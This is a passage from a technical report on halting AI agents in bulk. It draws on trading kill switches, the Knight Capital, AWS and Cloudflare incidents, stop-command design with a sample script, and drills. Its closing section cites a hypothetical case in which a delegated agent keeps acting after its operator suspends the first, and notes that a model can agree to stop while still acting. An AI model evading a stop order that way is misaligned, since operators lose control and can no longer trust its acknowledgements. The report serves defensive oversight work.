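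Over about 45 minutes, Knight's router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, involving 397 million shares in 154 stocks. The firm lost over $460 million, or roughly $10 million a minute. If the loss had built up evenly, a stop after five minutes would have limited it to about $51 million.

Knight had some warning. Starting at about 8:01, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. Senior staff noticed a large volume of unexpected positions as soon as the market opened, but they couldn't quickly find the source because positions from other systems went into the same account. The monitoring screen didn't show the account's $2 million limit, couldn't block orders and fell behind when trading was heavy.

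The SEC found that Knight had no procedure for halting the router when it malfunctioned and no guidance for staff on handling a serious incident. It concluded that technicians had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. Without that guidance, they looked for the fault while the router was still trading. In one attempt at a fix, they removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working correctly. This activated the old code on those servers, so they also began sending wrong orders.

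A bulk halt of all eight servers would have required no diagnosis. Knight would have lost some ordinary business while the router was off, but probably nothing close to $10 million a minute. The attempted repair is also a good reason to stop agents before trying to fix them. Reverting the latest change is a sensible first response to most software failures, but here it made things much worse because the system was still running.

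Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under its market access rule. That rule had required brokers to control such risks since 2011, so it already applied to Knight when the failure happened.

### Kill functions on exchanges

Article 12 of RTS 6, an EU regulation, requires investment firms that trade by algorithm to be able to cancel some or all of their outstanding orders immediately in an emergency, at every trading venue they use. A firm must also be able to identify which algorithm, and which trader, desk or client, is responsible for each order. The regulation has applied since 3 January 2018, according to Better Regulation's *Article 12 Kill functionality*.

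The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates the EU's financial regulators, says in *Kill functionality* (2017) that firms don't have to connect all their systems to one piece of software and may combine switches with written procedures. But a single decision must be enough to withdraw all orders, or any subset of them, immediately. If a firm does have one button for everything, ESMA recommends gradual procedures, because withdrawing every order at once can disturb the market.

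Article 12 covers only the cancellation of existing orders. If a firm cancels everything while its algorithm is still running, new orders can appear a moment later. Knight, which was outside EU law, needed to block new orders, and cancellation alone would have achieved little because so many of its orders had already become trades. Exchanges usually offer cancellation and blocking together. *Cancel Orders (Kill Switch)*, from Cboe, another American exchange operator, distinguishes a plain cancellation from a "kill switch", which cancels orders and blocks new ones.

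CME Group's kill switch also does both. According to CME Group's *Kill Switch*, blocking takes less than a second, while the cancellations may take longer. The company lists what the switch leaves alone:

- orders already waiting when a market is closed, or in the last 30 seconds before it opens
- mass quotes, which are sets of buying and selling prices that a firm submits together
- orders for systems other than CME Group's own core matching engines

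The switch works at three levels. The lowest is a single connection through which a firm sends orders, the next is the trading firm, and the highest is the clearing firm, which guarantees the trades of the firms below it. CME Group's *Enforcing Kill Switch* explains that kills at different levels are independent and that someone must lift each one at its own level. The same rule keeps an agent with its own stop from restarting when someone lifts only the stop on its workspace.

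Stopping several connections but not the whole firm takes a separate instruction for each connection. On another page, also called *Kill Switch*, CME Group promises a "one-step shutdown" of all of a firm's connections or a selected subset. Both descriptions can be true if the screen sends one instruction for every connection the user selects. A screen for halting agents in bulk would have to do the same, or it would be no quicker than pressing 1,200 buttons.

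### What carries over to agents

The most useful idea to copy from exchanges is separating blocking from cancelling. An exchange blocks new orders almost instantly, then cancels existing ones. A bulk halt should likewise block new launches before stopping running agents. A control that does only one of these can give a false sense of safety. CME Group's *Support from the CME Global Command Center (GCC)* warns that when its staff close a firm's connection, the firm's existing orders remain active unless it has chosen to have them cancelled on disconnection.

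Trading firms must also know who is responsible for each order. These records let a firm select one algorithm's orders in an emergency, and CQG's screen has a filter for this. Companies with thousands of agents likewise need equally reliable records of which agent took each action.

A third feature is an outside party that can halt activity on a firm's behalf. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584*, a companion rule in the handbook of the UK's financial regulator, the FCA, requires trading venues to be able to cancel a member's orders when the member is technically unable to, or when the order book contains erroneous duplicates. Similarly, a mail provider could offer to cancel duplicate emails for its customers, and a payment company could offer to cancel refunds it hasn't yet paid.

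Exchanges also handle resets separately from halts. At Cboe's futures exchange, a kill switch used by a clearing firm can be lifted only by contacting the exchange's trade desk, according to Cboe's *Resetting Kill Switches*. A platform could require the same for the most serious halts, provided that its desk is always staffed.

The main difference is that an exchange holds all of a firm's unexecuted orders in one place and in one standard form, so it can cancel each of them completely. An agent's unfinished work is spread over several systems, each with its own method of cancellation. The platform could come close to an exchange's kill switch for the faulty email tool, because every duplicate passes through that tool. If it had to stop 1,200 agents that write and run their own programs, it could block launches and model calls just as quickly, but it would have to look for the remaining work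 machine by machine.

Unlike an order waiting on an exchange, an agent can also start other agents. The closest equivalent at Knight was the router that sent the orders, so the firm had to stop the router as well as its orders. An operator may have several sources of new agents running at once, and if one is missed, it can keep starting agents while the operator stops the existing ones.

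## Scripted halts: commands, APIs and rehearsal

A scripted halt blocks launches, disables triggers, clears queues and stops agents, in that order. Someone writes the script beforehand so that a person or an alert can start all the steps with one command, which is easier than doing them by hand in a hurry. The script may also work when the console is down.

### When a command beats a screen

Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for a large share of the world's websites, had a network failure of just over two hours on 18 November 2025. According to Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), the outage also took down the tool that checks whether someone logging in to its dashboard is human. Customers couldn't log in to make urgent changes unless they already had an open session or an API token (a stored key for programs). If the shop's platform failed in the same way, a script with a stored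 token might still work, but not if its commands had to pass through the same failed login.

A command is also better when several regions must stop together. If three regions have separate consoles and each stop takes 15 seconds, the last region gets its order after 45 seconds. A script can send all three orders at once.

An alert can start a halt script automatically. If any agent has not stopped after the script runs, the script should page a person, because automatic stops can fail, as OpenAI's did in September 2026. The script must also work correctly when it is started forty times, since one fault may set off forty alerts.

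A command is slower and riskier to use when the operator has to write it from memory. At three characters a second, a 100-character command takes 33 seconds to type, and the price agent would write 66 wrong prices in that time. Typing errors can also change what a command does. Kubernetes' *KEP-3895* (2023), a design proposal, cites a user who meant to delete all the storage claims in one area of a system but typed "pv" instead of "pvc" and deleted every storage volume in the cluster.

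Most people at the shop should therefore use the button. For those who use the command line, the alert can include the complete command, ready to paste.

### One wrong input at Amazon

On the morning of 28 February 2017, an engineer at Amazon Web Services (AWS) was investigating a slow billing system for S3, a storage service that many websites and other Amazon services depend on. Following an established procedure, the engineer ran a command to remove a few servers. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1)*, one input was wrong, so the command removed many more servers than intended.

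Two essential parts of S3 lost so much capacity that AWS had to restart them completely. The restart took longer than expected, partly because AWS hadn't fully restarted them in its larger regions for many years. S3 was back to normal four hours and 17 minutes after the command. For the first two hours, AWS couldn't update the status of individual services on its public dashboard, because the dashboard's console depended on S3.

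AWS changed the tool to remove servers more slowly and to block any removal that would leave part of the system below its minimum capacity. It also began checking its other tools for similar gaps.

An emergency stop can't use these safeguards unchanged, because stopping agents slowly gives them more time to do harm, and a required minimum could keep two faulty agents running. It is better to check how many agents the command has selected. The operator could add "--expect 13", and the command would exit without stopping any if it found 9,400 agents. This takes almost no time when the number is right. The check should count agents, not runs, because a faulty trigger can multiply the runs while the operator is typing.

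### What a good stop command needs

The options below belong to an imaginary program called agentctl.

| Requirement | Example | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit scope | `--workspace harbour-shop` | Stopping everything because a name is missing |
| A reason | `--reason "wrong prices"` | A reset by someone who doesn't know about the fault |
| Dry run | `--dry-run` | Discovering only afterwards what the command selects |
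| A way to skip the prompt | `--yes` | A script that waits all night for someone to type "y" |
| Safe repetition | `--id` and an identifier | A second stop that someone has to lift separately |
| Waiting for a confirmed stop | `--wait` | Treating a requested stop as a confirmed one |
| Time limit | `20s` after `--wait` | Waiting forever for a region that has failed |
| Distinct exit codes | 0, 1, 3 or 4 | Treating a partial stop as a success |

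Scope is the most important part of a halt command. Some systems default to the widest scope when none is given. Upstash, which runs workflows for developers, warns in *bulk cancel workflow runs* that a request with no filter and no list of runs cancels every run. *Agent Kill-Switch* (2026), documentation from the small vendor OW-KAI Technologies, describes a similar design in which an empty agent ID blocks all of an organisation's agents. A script that failed to look up one agent's ID could therefore stop them all. It's safer to require an explicit "--everything" flag for a full halt.

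Requiring a reason for a halt helps whoever decides on the reset, but the reason should be short. OW-KAI recommends an incident number and a description, and gives "Security issue" as an example of a bad reason. That standard is fair for a reset, but during an emergency "wrong prices" is enough, and someone can add the details later. When an alert starts the script, the alert can supply the reason.

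If a command prompts for input and nobody is there to give it, the command should fail immediately and name the missing option. Flexprice's *output and scripting* describes a setting that does this in a billing product. According to LenserFight's *lf kill-switch*, the documentation of a small agent platform, an automated job that tries to stop one agent without the confirmation flag also gets an error, with a summary of what the stop would affect. However, LenserFight has renamed that flag for its platform-wide stop and tells customers to update their scripts. Anyone who missed the notice may find out about the change during an incident, so a stop command should accept its old options indefinitely.

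The exit code is a number a program returns when it ends, so other programs can tell how it went. By convention, 0 means success. Many programs return 2 when the user mistypes an option, so the codes here exclude 2.

| Exit code | Meaning | What should happen next |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Every agent in scope has a confirmed stop | Start investigating |
| 1 | No agent has a confirmed stop, for example because the workspace's name is wrong | Correct the command or use the backup |
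| 3 | Some agents have stopped and others haven't | Use a stronger control on the rest |
| 4 | No answer within the time limit | Assume the agents are running |

A "not found" response to a stop command can mean that the run has already ended or that the command went to the wrong place. kubectl, the command-line program for Kubernetes, has an option to treat this response as success. But in trpc-group's software for building agents, a cancellation normally has to reach the server that started the run, and any other server usually replies "404 Not Found" while the run continues. A stop script should treat "not found" as success only if it has other evidence that the run has ended.

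Partial success needs its own code because many systems accept a stop request and then carry out only some of it. AWS's *CancelRunBatch*, for a service that processes biological data, may cancel only some of the runs in a batch, and the user has to make a second request to see how many cancellations failed. Upstash waits up to a minute for a large cancellation, then returns an error code while the cancellation continues in the background, so a script could report a failure prematurely.

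OW-KAI's status labels could instead make a stop look more complete than it is. The system reports "success" and "delivered" once a messaging service has accepted the order, when the stop has only been requested. The status changes to "acknowledged" when an agent replies. In the published code, one reply is enough even if the order was for all of an organisation's agents. A script should compare the agents that have replied with the list of those that should have.

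### A script for three regions

Suppose the shop's platform has opened a third region, and the shop wants to stop its workspace in all three. This script uses ordinary tools, apart from the imaginary agentctl command.

```bash
#!/usr/bin/env bash
# Usage: stop-workspace WORKSPACE REASON [STOP-ID]
workspace=${1:?Which workspace?}
reason=${2:?Why?}
id=${3:-$(date -u +%Y%m%dT%H%M%SZ)}
regions=(europe america asia)
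pids=()
full=0
part=0

echo "Stop ID $id"
for region in "${regions[@]}"; do
  timeout 25 agentctl stop --region "$region" \
    --workspace "$workspace" --reason "$reason" \
    --id "$id" --yes --wait 20s --quiet &
  pids+=("$!")
done

for i in "${!regions[@]}"; do
  wait "${pids[$i]}"
  case $? in
    0)     result="STOPPED"; full=$((full + 1)) ;;
    3)     result="PARTLY STOPPED"; part=1 ;;
    4|124) result="UNKNOWN (no answer)" ;;
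    *)     result="FAILED" ;;
  esac
  echo "${regions[$i]}: $result"
done

echo "$full of ${#regions[@]} regions confirmed"
if [ "$full" -eq "${#regions[@]}" ]; then exit 0; fi
if [ "$((full + part))" -gt 0 ]; then exit 3; fi
exit 1
```

The script does not run without a workspace and a reason. The first loop sends the stop to each region, and the "&" at the end of the command lets the loop continue without waiting for a response. The second loop collects the results. Each region has 20 seconds to confirm, and the 25-second limit ends agentctl if it hangs.

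The operator types `stop-workspace harbour-shop "wrong prices"`, which takes about 14 seconds at the same typing speed as before. If the American region doesn't answer, the output is:

```
Stop ID 20261207T093104Z
europe: STOPPED
america: UNKNOWN (no answer)
asia: STOPPED
2 of 3 regions confirmed
```

Suppose Europe confirms after six seconds and Asia after nine. The script collects results in the order of its list, so Europe's line appears straight away but Asia's appears only after 20 seconds. Asia's agents still stop on time. Showing each result as it arrives would be worth the longer script.

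The American agents may still be changing prices, so the operator should go straight to the backup, which is to revoke the agents' key to the catalogue. Revoking the key works wherever the agents are running. The stops in Europe and Asia must stay in force, or the platform might move the American work there and restart it. The platform also has to keep the American stop order and, when the region comes back, apply it before any run starts.

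The script ends with exit code 3. If an alert started it, the alerting system should page someone for any code other than 0. The operator can repeat the command with the same stop ID. Europe and Asia then show as already stopped, and the command only needs to act on America.

If `timeout` or `agentctl` is missing from the operator's laptop, all three regions show "FAILED" at once and no halt order goes out. It's better to discover this in a rehearsal than in an emergency.

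### Three real commands

Temporal has a command that ends every workflow matching a query, and kubectl can delete everything with a given label, such as the pods (groups of running programs) that contain an agent. LangChain, which makes software for building and running agents, offers an API call for cancelling runs. These three widely used systems differ in whether they ask for confirmation and how soon they report back.

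| | Temporal | kubectl | LangChain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command | `temporal workflow terminate --query …` | `kubectl delete pods -l app=price-agent` | `POST /runs/cancel` |
| Default prompt | Yes, when it selects by query | No | No |
| If no person is present | Unspecified in the command's reference entry, so a script needs `--yes` | It deletes the pods | It cancels the runs |
| Waiting for the end | A separate command shows the progress of the batch | It waits by default | An option for single runs, off by default |
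| What may start afterwards | New workflows from a schedule | Replacement pods | New runs |

Before terminating workflows, a Temporal user can preview the effect by running a count with the same query. The count includes workflows that have already finished, unless the query excludes them. Termination gives a workflow's code no chance to clean up. Temporal's cancel command lets the code clean up, so it is closer to a controlled stop, but it depends on that code, which may be faulty. Giving a reason for the stop is optional, and the field defaults to the user's name.

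Temporal runs a bulk termination as a batch job. Its older command-line tool, now deprecated, processed 50 requests a second by default. At that rate, terminating 1,200 workflows takes 24 seconds and terminating 30,000 takes ten minutes. A script therefore has to track the job's progress rather than report success as soon as the job starts.

In Kubernetes, *kubectl delete* doesn't ask for confirmation by default, so a mistyped label can delete the wrong resources. Its documentation describes a dry run and a flag, "-i", that lists everything selected and asks for a "y" before deleting. KEP-3895 explains that the developers couldn't make this prompt the default because it would have broken compatibility with existing uses of the command. A company designing a stop command has to decide before the first release whether it will ask for confirmation by default.

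If the user answers kubectl's confirmation prompt with anything other than "y", kubectl cancels the deletion but returns 0, the same exit code as for a successful deletion. A script could therefore report success while every pod is still running. Kubernetes (2025) has since introduced personal settings that can turn the prompt on by default, so the same script might ask for confirmation on one engineer's laptop and not on another's. A stop script can disable these settings by setting KUBERC to "off".

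A deleted pod gets a grace period to shut down, normally 30 seconds, and the price agent could write up to 60 wrong prices in that time. The "--now" option reduces the grace period to one second. The "--force" option is worse for an emergency stop because kubectl no longer waits for confirmation that the processes have ended, and they may keep running. Many pods also have a controller that replaces them if they disappear, so the operator has to delete or disable the controller first.

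LangChain's *cancel run* describes a bulk call that can cancel a list of runs or every run with a given status across a deployment. The status can be "pending", "running" or "all". An emergency stop should use "all", because pending runs would otherwise start a moment later. To stop one agent among several, an operator has to look up its run IDs first. By default, the cancel request returns as soon as LangChain accepts it, so a script should keep listing the runs until none is active.

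None of the three commands is a complete emergency stop, because each ends existing work without preventing new work from starting. A team could build a complete stop with a script that blocks new work, runs the command, and then checks the result.

### The kill switch that broke Cloudflare

On 5 December 2025, Cloudflare used a kill switch designed to disable faulty rules in the software that inspects traffic. The switch had worked many times before, but this time customers accounting for about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic started getting errors. Cloudflare (2025) gives an unusually frank explanation of the failure.

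While Cloudflare was rolling out protection against a newly discovered weakness in popular web software, staff decided to turn off an internal testing tool that couldn't handle the change. They followed their written procedure and applied the kill switch to the tool's rules. But those rules were activated by an "execute" rule, which runs another set of rules, and nobody had ever applied the switch to a rule of that type. The software correctly skipped the rule, but a later step tried to read the rule's missing results and crashed because of an error that had been in the code for years.

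The change reached the whole network within about a minute. Automated alerts led Cloudflare to declare an incident at 08:50, three minutes after the change, but it didn't reverse the change until 09:11, and the reversal took another minute to spread. Staff may have spent some of the 21 minutes between the declaration and the reversal trying to reach the tools they needed, because Cloudflare later said its own security controls had kept staff from those tools in both this outage and the November one.

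The Surfing Complexity blog post *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) describes the outage as a case of being burned by a system meant to improve reliability. The outage isn't a reason to avoid kill switches. Cloudflare had used its switch successfully before, but only on some types of rule, which didn't show that it would work on others. An agent platform likewise has to test its stop on agents that are waiting for a reply, are paused, have started child agents or are halfway through a payment.

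There was also no need to hurry, since the testing tool didn't affect customers' traffic. Cloudflare now plans to introduce nearly all configuration changes gradually, and agent operators should do the same. To retire an agent, they can switch it off in one region first and reserve the fast route for emergencies. They will then rarely use the fast route, so they have to test it deliberately.

### Emergency credentials

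"Break glass" procedures give certain people extra permissions in an emergency. Cloudflare is revising its own after the two outages so that staff can reach the right tools faster, without giving up its normal security against intruders.

This is easier for an emergency stop because the shop could store a key that can only stop agents in its workspace. OW-KAI's examples use the same kind of administrator key to block and unblock agents, so a stolen key could also restart them. The shop could exclude the fraud-check agent from the emergency key and give that agent's two authorised people a separate key.

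The key must be created before an emergency, and at least two people should be able to get it without the company's normal login or its internal network. An encrypted file on each on-call laptop would be enough, with a sealed paper copy in the office. Agents must not have access to either copy.

The service that receives the stop must also be able to check the key on its own. If it relies on the company's login system to do this, the key won't work when that system is down. Each use of the key should be logged outside the platform and trigger an immediate message to everyone on call, so that they notice quickly if someone uses a stolen key. If the log is unavailable, the stop should go ahead anyway.

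Stored keys tend to expire unnoticed. SANS, a security training organisation, asks companies how long they would need to replace every credential, and when they last did it "for real rather than on paper". The shop can use this key in every drill and replace it afterwards, so that it always knows when the key was last replaced.

### Drills

A scripted halt can break whenever someone updates the platform, renames an option or moves an agent to a new server. If it breaks on a random day, operators who run weekly drills will find the fault after three or four days on average, compared with about 15 days for monthly drills and about six months for yearly ones.

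The simplest drill uses a harmless agent. Suppose the shop sets up one that sends a message to a test mailbox every second, using its own key to the mail provider. It runs on the live platform, because a drill on a practice system doesn't show that the live one works. Once a month, an alert reports that the agent has gone wrong, and whoever is on call has to stop it with the emergency key. The times below are invented.

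| Stage | Ends when | Measured by | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Someone opens the alert | The paging system | 95 seconds |
| Reaching the control | The stop command is complete | The operator's terminal | 70 seconds |
| Propagation and in-flight actions | The last message arrives | The test mailbox | 9 seconds |
| Loss of access | The mail provider refuses the agent's key | A computer outside the platform | 14 minutes |

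The agent stopped sending 174 seconds after the alert, but for most of the next 14 minutes, any program with the key could still have sent email. The outside computer measures how long the key keeps working by trying it every few seconds until the provider refuses it.

OW-KAI also recommends monthly drills, and its sample script checks that the stop took less than half a second. But the script uses a test agent on a practice system and relies on the platform's own measurement. The published code leaves the function that should stop the agent's work empty for each customer to write. A customer who forgot to write it could pass the drill with an agent that acknowledges the order and keeps working.

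The table has no row for the time spent deciding whether to stop the agent, because people in a drill already know they are supposed to. The shop could sometimes send a false alarm so that they have to check the evidence first. Unannounced drills would give more realistic times, but Hawaii's false missile alert resulted from one. If the shop tries them, the drill's key should be able to stop only the harmless agent, and the operator should have no reason to use another key.

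The drill should end with a reset, because an operator who has seen an agent come back safely several times has less reason to hesitate over stopping it. After S3's long restart, AWS said it would improve recovery times. Cloudflare has promised more frequent exercises so that every team knows its procedures.

### The proposal for stand-down drills

In November 2026, an opinion piece in Homeland Security Newswire proposed that organisations give an agent no access to their systems until a "stand-down drill" has shown that it obeys an order to stop. The proposal is aimed especially at national security and critical infrastructure, where defence buyers could write the drill into their requirements.

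Its argument rests on the difference between the model and the software around it, which connects the model to files, accounts and tools. Even a model that convincingly agrees to stop can keep acting if that software still lets it use the tools. The drill therefore checks the agent's access and activity.

OW-KAI's sample code shows why such a drill should test agents together, even when none of them misbehaves. All of an organisation's agents appear to collect orders from one shared queue, and each deletes every order it reads, including those meant for other agents. A stop order would always reach an agent running alone, but with thirteen agents, the wrong one might read and delete it first. The vendor's finished product may work differently, but a drill with a single agent could never reveal this kind of fault.

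Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, an opinion piece from October 2026, describes a similar failure in a hypothetical military supply system. An operator suspends the system's authority to redirect shipments, and the main screen acknowledges the order, but a second agent, to which the first had delegated work, keeps redirecting them through another service. It recommends that defence programmes test for this under stress and confirm the result from independent records. Operators would also have to show they can continue essential work without the AI.

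The two proposals are sensible, but neither reports an actual drill. "No access until sure" is also too strict if taken literally, because a drill can't test revoking access that the agent doesn't have. The first drills therefore need test accounts that resemble the real ones. Even then, passing shows only that the stop works under the conditions tested, as Cloudflare discovered with a switch it had already used in practice. A buyer could reasonably ask for a drill before granting access, another whenever the agent gets a new tool, and regular drills after that.
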